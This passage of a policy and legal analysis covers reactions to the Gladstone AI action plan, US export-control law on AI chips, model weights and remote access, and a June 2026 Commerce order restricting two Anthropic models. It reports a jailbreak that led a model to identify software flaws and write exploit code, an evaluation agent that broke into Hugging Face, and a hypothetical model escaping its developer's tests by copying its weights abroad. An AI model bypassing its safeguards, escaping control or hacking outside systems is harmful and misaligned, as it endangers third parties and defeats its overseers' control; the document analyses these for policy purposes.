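In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said he saw "a lot of hype" in the report but also many real threats. Mowshowitz already shared most of the authors' worries but thought their evidence would not persuade an informed skeptic. The most alarming statements came from a few of the roughly 200 interviewees, and a skeptic could assume that these were simply the most worried. Mowshowitz wanted to know what share of the interviewees thought their laboratory was unprepared. He also noted that nobody had reported a theft of model weights, although the authors thought that attempts would probably succeed and that some might already have.

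Jeremie Harris told TIME that many of the staff believed they would lose their influence inside the laboratories if they spoke publicly. This explains why the plan does not name them, but it could have reported how many gave each answer without identifying anyone. Their 2024 complaint about weak containment has since become more credible, because a similar failure occurred in July 2026, when an agent in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

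The action plan recognized the main technical weakness of compute limits, which is that developers can get the same abilities from less computing as methods improve. It warned that controlling AI through compute might eventually become impractical. It suggested that the new agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but acknowledged that this might harm American industry and prove unworkable. One reader of Mowshowitz's review pointed out that a legal cap would itself push researchers to get more out of each operation.

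Compute limits could still serve a narrower purpose, as a first filter for deciding which models a rule covers. In 2025 the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told a California working group that they are excellent for this and that capability tests are a promising complement. Harris and colleagues combined the two in a basic way by adding the MMLU score, but their warning about manipulated tests applies here too. A developer that wanted to stay in Tier 2 would have a reason to hold its model's score down to 69%.

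Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, questioned the proposal to ban the publication of powerful models' weights. He agreed that open models made the risks harder for officials to manage, but asked TIME whether a ban would just move open-source developers to Europe. Edouard Harris called open source "overall massively positive for the world" and said the team had looked hard for an alternative to a ban. He argued that once users have a model's weights, they can cheaply strip its safeguards, and the developer can never take the weights back. DeepSeek's release supports Allen's point about the limits of American law, but it does not refute Harris's point about irreversibility.

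Allen also thought the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban training above a fixed compute limit without an outside shock. Federal policy at the time used compute thresholds only to trigger reporting and other requirements, not to ban training runs. Mowshowitz answered that a reporting threshold would have seemed just as unlikely a year or two earlier. Jeremie Harris defended the plan as a way to protect the industry, because one of the worst outcomes he could imagine was a catastrophe that shut down AI research for everyone.

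In Mowshowitz's reading, the action plan also did little or nothing to address the possibility that the government would regulate badly, or that large companies would eventually bend the new agency to their own advantage. He also found little or no explanation of why China would join an international system whose supply-chain controls favored the United States and its allies.

### What became of the recommendations

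The licensing agency has not been created. On the day Gladstone AI published its plan, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, released the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a model bill to match the plan's fourth step. The bill included permits, liability rules, hardware monitoring and emergency powers. Gladstone AI followed with a policy guide for Congress. Neither the bill nor the guide led to a federal law, although similar ideas have since appeared in the FRONTIER Act and in OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) examined in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

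Export controls came closer to what the Gladstone plan recommended. The United States had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the January 2025 rule would have capped exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it a few months later. There is no sign that the plan caused any of these decisions, and the restrictions on China began before any of it was written.

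The government also took up parts of the second and third steps, though again it had started earlier. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI called for testing standards and required some developers to report large training runs. The Commerce Department set up its testing center, now CAISI, the following month. In 2024 NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications policy, recommended more government research on AI risks and more expert staff. But the Biden administration rejected the course Gladstone favored on open models, advising that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights," as quoted in CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*.

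Federal policy then moved further from the plan. President Trump revoked several of Biden's AI directives in January 2025 and in July created a program to promote American AI abroad, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Gladstone had wanted developers to face more liability, but the administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* ordered a review of Federal Trade Commission cases to remove theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation."

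### What the State Department could have done itself

The State Department could have carried out most of the diplomacy in the fifth step under its existing powers. Harris and colleagues wanted American missions to discuss catastrophic AI risk with heads of state, and wanted foreign aid to help partner governments build expertise. They also asked the US ambassador to the United Nations to start work on an intergovernmental commission on frontier AI. Mowshowitz did not object to any of this, but he doubted it would achieve much and noted that a UN group on AI was already meeting.

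The department could also have opened negotiations on the joint supply-chain regime and the treaty, though Congress would probably have had to pass a law to bind American laboratories. At home, it could have trained its own staff, joined contingency planning and decided whether to monitor AI as it monitored weapons. Its nonproliferation bureau had ordered the study to inform that decision.

The other steps depended mainly on other institutions. The Commerce Department was responsible for chip exports. The president needed statutory authority to impose the temporary safety rules, and Congress would have to create the licensing agency, the liability rules and the criminal penalties.

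Some of what the government has done since resembles the plan. The incident channel with China is the kind of diplomacy the plan called for, and the announced focus of the Bureau of Emerging Threats fits its weaponization category. An International AI Agency looks unachievable while the White House opposes any drift toward "global governance."

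## Export control law: what counts as an export

The Gladstone plan relied on the Commerce Department to restrict exports of AI chips, which the department could already do under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). ECRA covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a company to get a license before exporting such an item. A willful violation carries the same maximum penalties as under the Arms Export Control Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that ECRA, unlike earlier export statutes, has no expiration date.

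How far this power extends to AI depends largely on what counts as an export. Shipping chips to Shanghai clearly does. The term is harder to apply to a file of model weights, and harder still to apply to a question that someone in Shanghai types into a model running in Virginia.

### What Congress wanted export controls to do

Congress listed the purposes of export controls in a policy statement in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. They include preserving American military superiority and keeping items from being used in terrorism, hostile military programs or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. These purposes cover most of the misuse that people fear from frontier models.

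The list does not cover accidents. It includes disruption of critical infrastructure, but only through activities "undertaken specifically to cause" it, so it would not cover a case where a developer lost control of a model and the model shut down a power grid.

The policy statement also limits controls to what is necessary and requires officials to consider the effect on the economy first. Congress warned that controls imposed by the United States alone are generally less effective when buyers can easily get the same item elsewhere, which may become true of many AI models.

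Companies would find these limits hard to enforce because ECRA exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which companies usually sue agencies. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or went beyond what ECRA allows.

### Items, exports and exceptions

BIS applies the statute through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They cover "items," which can be goods, software or technology. Technology here means information, such as a blueprint, needed to develop, produce or use something. The regulations apply to all items in the United States and to American items anywhere in the world. They also apply to many foreign products that contain enough controlled American parts or depend on American technology or equipment. This lets BIS control the chips a Taiwanese manufacturer makes for Nvidia.

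The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the chapter of the regulations that defines their scope, describes several ways an item can move:

- An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner," including over the internet.
- A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.
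- A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

Only some exports need a license. BIS publishes a Commerce Control List, on which each entry has a code and a set of destinations to which exports require a license. Advanced AI chips, for example, are in entry 3A090. Anything subject to the regulations but not on the list falls into a residual category called EAR99, and a company can usually ship it without a license. License exceptions waive the requirement for some listed items under certain conditions.

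Other controls depend on the recipient or the purpose. Even an ordinary item may need a license if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign companies and organizations, or if the exporter knows that the item will help make a chemical weapon. BIS can also restrict what Americans do for foreign weapons programs or certain military intelligence services, even if they send no item.

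Software and information generally fall outside the regulations once their owner makes them available to the public without restriction, for example by posting them on the internet. The results of basic research that scientists intend to publish are also exempt. A developer that posts a model's weights for anyone to download would therefore normally remove them from BIS's control, even though foreign governments could then download them too.

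BIS has excluded some published encryption software from this exemption, along with computer files that are ready to run on a machine that makes guns. It could try to exclude model weights too, but a developer would probably raise the free-speech argument that Daniel Bernstein won with in the 1990s.

### How BIS reviews a license

Suppose an American distributor wants to sell a thousand Nvidia H200 chips to a Chinese cloud company. It files an application with BIS that describes the chips, the buyer and the intended use. Under an executive order that President Clinton signed in 1995, BIS has nine days to check the application and refer it to the State, Defense and Energy departments. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats silence as no objection.

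If the departments disagree, the application goes to a committee with a Commerce Department chair, who makes the decision. A department that objects can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting certain pauses, such as waiting for the applicant to supply information.

Until January 2026, officials would have presumed that they should deny this sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200 and less powerful chips. Under the rule, total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from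 using the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

### How an is-informed letter differs

BIS can also require a single company to get a license for an item that did not previously need one, by sending the company an "is-informed" letter. It usually does this because of a risk that the item will be diverted to a prohibited user or use. For foreign-made products, the regulations allow officials to give this notice orally if they follow up in writing within two working days. The government does not publish the letters.

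Chip companies are familiar with these letters. In August 2022, the government informed Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, about six weeks before BIS issued a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that private letters about particular buyers commonly come before broader public restrictions. In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent such a letter to Anthropic, the first time it had used one on released AI models.

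Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee the following month that "is informed" letters do not require formal approval from State, Defense and Energy, according to S&P Global (2026). Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing open rules that apply equally to everyone.

The letter requires the company to stop shipping immediately. The company can apply for a license, and the other departments then give their views, but it cannot ship while it waits. This helps if thousands of people are already using a dangerous model, since a 90-day review would come too late. The drawback is that one department can act on evidence that neither the public nor the rest of the government has examined.

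### Chips

BIS has repeatedly revised its October 2022 restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), by autumn 2026 exporters needed a license to send such chips to about 40 countries, and to any company, wherever it operated, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. BIS had confirmed in guidance on May 31 that the rule covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials disputed whether the rule had ever had a loophole.

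Chinese companies that could not buy American AI chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips as data centers there began serving Chinese customers. Some of the chips were probably also smuggled to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows the center will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance," BIS's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*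 (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

At typical efficiency, 750 H100s would take about two years to match the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and nearly fifty years to match that of xAI's Grok 4. The limit therefore allows small projects but not a frontier training run. Linked data centers count as one. A company might rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected centers, but training a single large model across them would be much harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

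The November rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, where certain preapproved companies are exempt.

At the end of 2026, a Chinese company's main legal routes to American AI chips looked like this:

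| Route | US license |
|---|---|
| Buying H200s or less powerful AI chips for use in China | Required for controlled chips; officials review each application on its merits if it meets the January conditions |
| Buying more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, for use in China | Required; officials presume denial |
| Buying advanced chips through a subsidiary in a third country | Required, because the requirement follows the parent company |
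| Renting more than the November limit in a foreign data center | The chip supplier or data center needs one; officials review each application on its merits |
| Renting chips that stay in the United States | Generally not required, because no chip goes abroad |

### Model weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

Uploading model weights to a server in another country fits the ordinary meaning of an export. But a developer can store encrypted weights abroad without exporting them if it keeps the keys from outsiders, meets BIS's encryption standards and does not intentionally store them in a country under a US arms embargo.

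The law is less clear about foreign employees inside the United States. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code, the form of a program that programmers write and read, but not object code, the form that a computer runs. Model weights are not quite source code or object code. Giving a French engineer in San Francisco access to them is an export to France if they count as technology, but not if the law treats them like object code.

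The Biden administration tried to resolve some of this with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule). The rule limited chip exports to most of the world and added model weights to the technology part of the control list as entry 4E091. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It excluded models less capable than the best published one, since controlling them would have achieved little.

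Under the rule, a developer would have needed a license to send such weights to any foreign country, with an exception mainly for companies based in the United States or 18 close allies. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on controlled chips, as well as modified copies. It did not restrict training or internal use in the United States.

Sources give different dates for the end of the AI Diffusion Rule because the government abandoned it in stages. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and appeared in the *Federal Register* two days later, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), dated May 13, called off the rule before that deadline.

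That press release did not repeal the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that one version of the release "announced" a rescission and another, dated May 12, "initiated" one. The Commerce Department told the auditors that it had only begun the process and the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO concluded that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

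BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reported that BIS planned to finish the repeal by September 30, the end of the fiscal year. BIS completed the repeal in the November 19 rule, which removed the entry for model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this part of the rule took effect the same day.

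The AI Diffusion Rule was therefore law for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it. Since its repeal, no entry on the control list names model weights. Unless an entry covers them without naming them, a developer can probably send them to most private buyers abroad without a license. It still needs a license to send them to a blacklisted company or a country under a broad embargo, or for a prohibited weapons or intelligence use. BIS can also impose further license requirements by letter.

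### Remote access

The most dangerous use of an American model by a foreigner may involve only questions and answers sent over the internet, with no transfer of the model itself. Renting chips in a distant data center is similar because the chips aren't transferred either, but customers run their own programs on them.

BIS addressed this kind of arrangement in three advisory opinions. In 2009, it advised that providing computing power over the internet is not an export because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the passage. In 2011, BIS concluded that cloud providers did not need deemed export licenses for foreign technicians who might see their customers' data. In 2014, it applied similar reasoning to software that customers use online without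 downloading.

The law firm Mayer Brown wrote on Mondaq (2026) that industry had relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still posted them on its website in mid-2026. The opinions do not settle every question about AI. If a model gave a foreign user unpublished instructions for making a controlled item, BIS could argue that the answer itself was an export of technology, even though the model was not transferred. That argument would cover only some dangerous answers, and none that merely repeated published information.

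In 2026, the government twice took a broader view of its powers. The June letter to Anthropic treated access to a model as something BIS could license. The November rule restricted rented computing by controlling the hardware. If a foreign data center starts using its American chips to serve Chinese companies above the limit, BIS considers the change an in-country transfer, even if the chips don't move. BIS also maintains that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023, including those where a restricted company uses more than half of a data center's computing power.

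WilmerHale doubted that ECRA allows all of this. The firm noted that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expressly let the agency regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown likewise took the bill as a sign that BIS needs more authority. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power an agency already has.

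The statute gives BIS some support, because its definition of an export says that the term "includes" shipments, transmissions and releases of technology, which leaves some room for other acts. But since *Loper Bright*, a judge would interpret the definition independently, and courts give more weight to an agency's view if the agency has held it consistently. The three advisory opinions would count against BIS.

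The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. It had not become law by November 18, when WilmerHale published its analysis, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027. The bill concerns access by foreign persons, so it would remove much of the doubt about BIS's authority over foreign users but not over Americans.

### Staff, money and the blacklist

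BIS asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. At the July 2026 hearing, some members questioned whether money was the main problem. BIS had not added anyone to its blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS figures that S&P Global cited. Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

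The pause probably reflects policy more than a shortage of staff. In November 2025, BIS suspended a rule that extended the blacklist to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. The one-year suspension was part of a trade truce with China, and more money for investigators would not change such a decision. The Vanguard USA reported that the government wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a special entity list in November 2026, so the pause may not last.

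Enforcing the November rule will be demanding. BIS expects chip suppliers to find out who uses foreign data centers and who owns those customers. If a data center refuses to provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping the chips. This shifts much of the investigation to companies, though BIS still needs staff to check what the companies report.

BIS relies on others for technical advice about AI models, including whether a model is dangerous enough to justify an order like the June letter. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis before the letter, he said that this work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI.

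### From stolen weights to a runaway agent

Export law best fits the theft of model weights by a foreign state. A hacker who copies the weights to a server abroad has sent them out of the United States. The regulations also cover people who use a password to release controlled software or technology to themselves, and insiders who knowingly hand over the password. An insider who sends the weights to a foreign intelligence service may well break export law even though the weights are no longer on the control list. As with the State Department's controls, the threat of punishment does little to deter a foreign hacker. BIS can attach security conditions to a license, but it has no general authority to tell developers how to protect their servers.

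BIS's authority is doubtful when a foreign user accesses a dangerous model over the internet. Its advisory opinions suggest that ordinary use is not an export, but in 2026 BIS acted on the assumption that it can be. Its authority is stronger if the developer knows that the user is building a biological weapon, because the controls on Americans' support for weapons programs apply even when no item crosses the border. But a developer that suspects nothing would have no reason to apply for a license.

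Export law gives agencies very little power over an American who uses a model at home to prepare mass harm. Part 734 expressly excludes transfers of software and technology between people in the United States if the recipient is not a foreign person. ECRA lets the president control the activities of Americans, "wherever located", that relate to certain weapons, and the government could try to stretch this to cover a domestic plot. But BIS uses this power mainly to stop Americans from helping foreign programs, and prosecutors have more direct laws to use against someone planning an attack inside the United States.

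BIS has almost as little power over a model that escapes during its developer's own tests. It could send a letter requiring the laboratory to get a license for its foreign employees, which might badly disrupt the work, but the American staff could continue the run. If the model copied its own weights to a server abroad, and the weights needed a license, BIS could treat the copy as an illegal export and fine the company without proving intent, but only after the escape. An agent that broke into foreign computers without sending controlled software or technology would probably not be exporting anything.

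### Chips as an indirect safeguard

BIS can do more than these four situations show, because they leave out models that foreign companies build. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and American companies design most of them. By restricting who gets the chips, BIS can limit how many laboratories can build a dangerous model, whether the danger is misuse or loss of control. It doesn't have to predict what the model will do or prove that anyone has bad intentions. The November rule says its restrictions are meant to make it harder for companies in countries of concern to train advanced models.

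Chip controls could also make it harder to steal American model weights from overseas servers. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let some foreign data centers import chips more freely if they met security standards. BIS could put similar conditions in individual export licenses.

The argument is weaker than it was when BIS introduced the controls. DeepSeek's R1 showed that a Chinese developer could match an older American model with far less computing, and since January 2026 Chinese companies have had a legal way to obtain the H200. Chip controls are also less effective against the theft of model weights, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. A state that stole a frontier model's weights could run the model on hardware well below the November limit, though it would have trouble serving millions of users.

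Above all, the controls do not restrict American developers, which build most frontier models. A laboratory in California can buy as many chips as it can afford and train any model on them without BIS approval.

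## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an is-informed letter to bar foreigners from two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. The department assumed that export law applies when a person abroad types a question into a model on an American server, although advisory opinions from its Bureau of Industry and Security suggested otherwise. It withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

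### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model but have different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. According to the company, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

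Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations helped test these safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the release. An unnamed person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This person is the only source for that claim and is not neutral in the dispute.

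Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to press reports summarized in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also spoke by phone with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

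Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to Business Standard, which quoted Bloomberg's copy. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a license.

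Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it turned off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the letter did not cover. Reddie (2026) noted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

News reports differ on whether the letter gave a reason. Bloomberg said Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, and Anthropic said the letter lacked specific details of the government's concern. Reuters reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. These accounts are consistent if the letter named a legal category of risk without giving the facts behind it. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which discusses the published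 text, supports this reading. It found that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

### The dispute over the bypass

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the most detailed public defense of the order. In remarks quoted by Rozenshtein, he said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable, and that officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused and "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety." An unnamed senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

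Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. The company later tested other models on the same material, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders with access to those models and to Amazon's report could check it. The result covers only the examples in the report, so it doesn't rule out that someone could have used the same method to get more out of Fable 5 than out of a weaker model. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market policy group, Anthropic said that the method exposed no capability unique to Mythos, and a security researcher who had seen the findings told reporters that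 they consisted of questions normal defenders would ask. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported that more than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

Whether Anthropic had refused a reasonable request matters more, because a refusal would make the letter a last resort. Anthropic's June 12 statement mentions no such request. Neither side has published a record of the calls that settles the point.

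Some critics suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year over limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. R Street pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faced no similar control even though the same technique worked on it. Two weeks later, however, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The government was therefore worried about more than Anthropic, although it threatened Anthropic with prosecution and only made a request of OpenAI.

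### The June 26 and June 30 letters

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reported that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Brown that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. He removed the license requirement for organizations listed in an annex and for foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. He could change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*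 (2026). The annex gave Lutnick a say over individual customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to that kind of control in general, writing that week that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers."

The letter left Fable 5 under the full requirement, so officials released Mythos 5 first even though it had fewer safeguards. They may have considered who could use each model as well as what it could do, since Mythos 5 went to known organizations while Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account.

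Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests. Anthropic said researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong." If that is CAISI's view, it is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account of a grave failure, though safeguards that are strong overall can still have one serious weakness.

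Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30. His letter, as The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quoted it, said Anthropic had agreed to do three things:

- detect and address security risks in the models proactively;
- work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models;
- tell the government about any malicious activity.

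Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald. Anthropic announced a longer list of commitments the same day. It promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and access to their safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard.

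The export rules and the actual availability of the models differed at each stage:

| Letter | License required for Mythos 5 | License required for Fable 5 | Customers with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | For any foreign person | For any foreign person | None |
| June 26 | For foreign persons, except at listed organizations and Anthropic | For any foreign person | Listed organizations, for Mythos 5 only |
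| June 30 | Requirement withdrawn | Requirement withdrawn | The public, for Fable 5 (from July 1); a set of US organizations, for Mythos 5 |

On June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government before offering Mythos 5 to more partners in the United States and abroad. The company no longer needed a license for this, so the government's influence came from the agreement and the chance of another letter.

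### The two provisions Lutnick cited

The June 12 letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), that authorizes interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security, including controls imposed by notice to a particular exporter. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power.

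The other is a BIS regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b). It lets the agency require a license for any item subject to the export regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a military intelligence user, or serve a military intelligence purpose, in China, Russia, Venezuela or certain other countries.

BIS can use § 744.22(b) immediately and without other departments, but the regulation covers a short list of countries. The statute has no such list, but it applies to technologies that several departments have identified together through a process that includes public notice and comment.

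On June 18, four House members asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it. Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin put twelve questions to him in their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).

Kessler said at the July hearing that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global. That is a good answer for § 744.22(b) but a weaker one for the statute, because identifying a new technology is a different step from reviewing a license or sending a letter.

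The department could reply that it published a notice in 2018 asking for comments on controlling emerging technologies, including AI. But that notice discussed AI in broad terms, years before either model existed, and the government would have to persuade a judge that it was enough to justify singling out two commercial products.

### Whether a model is "technology"

Either provision applies only if the models are items that BIS can control, and technology is the most obvious category. Rozenshtein considered model weights the clearest fit. The AI Diffusion Rule had already treated some weights as technology, but Lutnick's letter did not rely on that rule's entry for them, which was not being enforced.

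Mayer Brown identified two problems with Lutnick's letter. It controlled the models themselves rather than their weights or source code, which the department had never done before, and it did not specify which item the models were needed to develop, produce or use. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, so its drafters were not thinking of systems like Fable 5.

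The government could answer that § 744.22(b) covers every kind of item, so a model need not count as technology. If it isn't technology, it is presumably software, which BIS also controls. This answer would help with exports to other countries but not with foreign users inside the United States, because the deemed export rule covers only technology and source code. The ECRA provision would not help either if the model were only software, because it covers only technology.

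The Harvard essay suggested that Anthropic might have a defense, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. This defense looks weak to the extent that it depends on Fable 5's many users, since the company had given them access to a service but not the software itself. Anthropic had never opened Mythos 5 to the public.

### Whether using a model releases it

The government's case is weakest on ordinary use of the models. For a foreign user inside the United States, the case depends on whether access counts as a "release." The Harvard essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. For users abroad, there is an export only if something leaves the country, and BIS's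 advisory opinions found that using a computer or program remotely does not transfer it to the user.

Commerce could argue that users can copy the model's abilities from its answers. In distillation, a developer asks one model a very large number of questions and trains another on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this with its models, and the government could cite those accusations as evidence.

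The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backward from object code to something like the source code, but the deemed export rule still excludes object code. It would be strange to treat access to a model as a release just because the model could be copied, when the same possibility does not make access to object code a release. Distillation also takes far more questions than most people ask, so it might justify a limit on bulk use but is a poor reason to cut off one programmer in Toronto.

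Rozenshtein suggested another argument that avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the model's answer. An individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and no category of answers, and it required a license before anyone had asked a question. Mayer Brown thought the letter could be read more narrowly, as aimed at the models' offensive capabilities. On that reading, the government would still have to explain why it banned harmless answers too. Rozenshtein thought it would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate harmless answers from harmful ones, which depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

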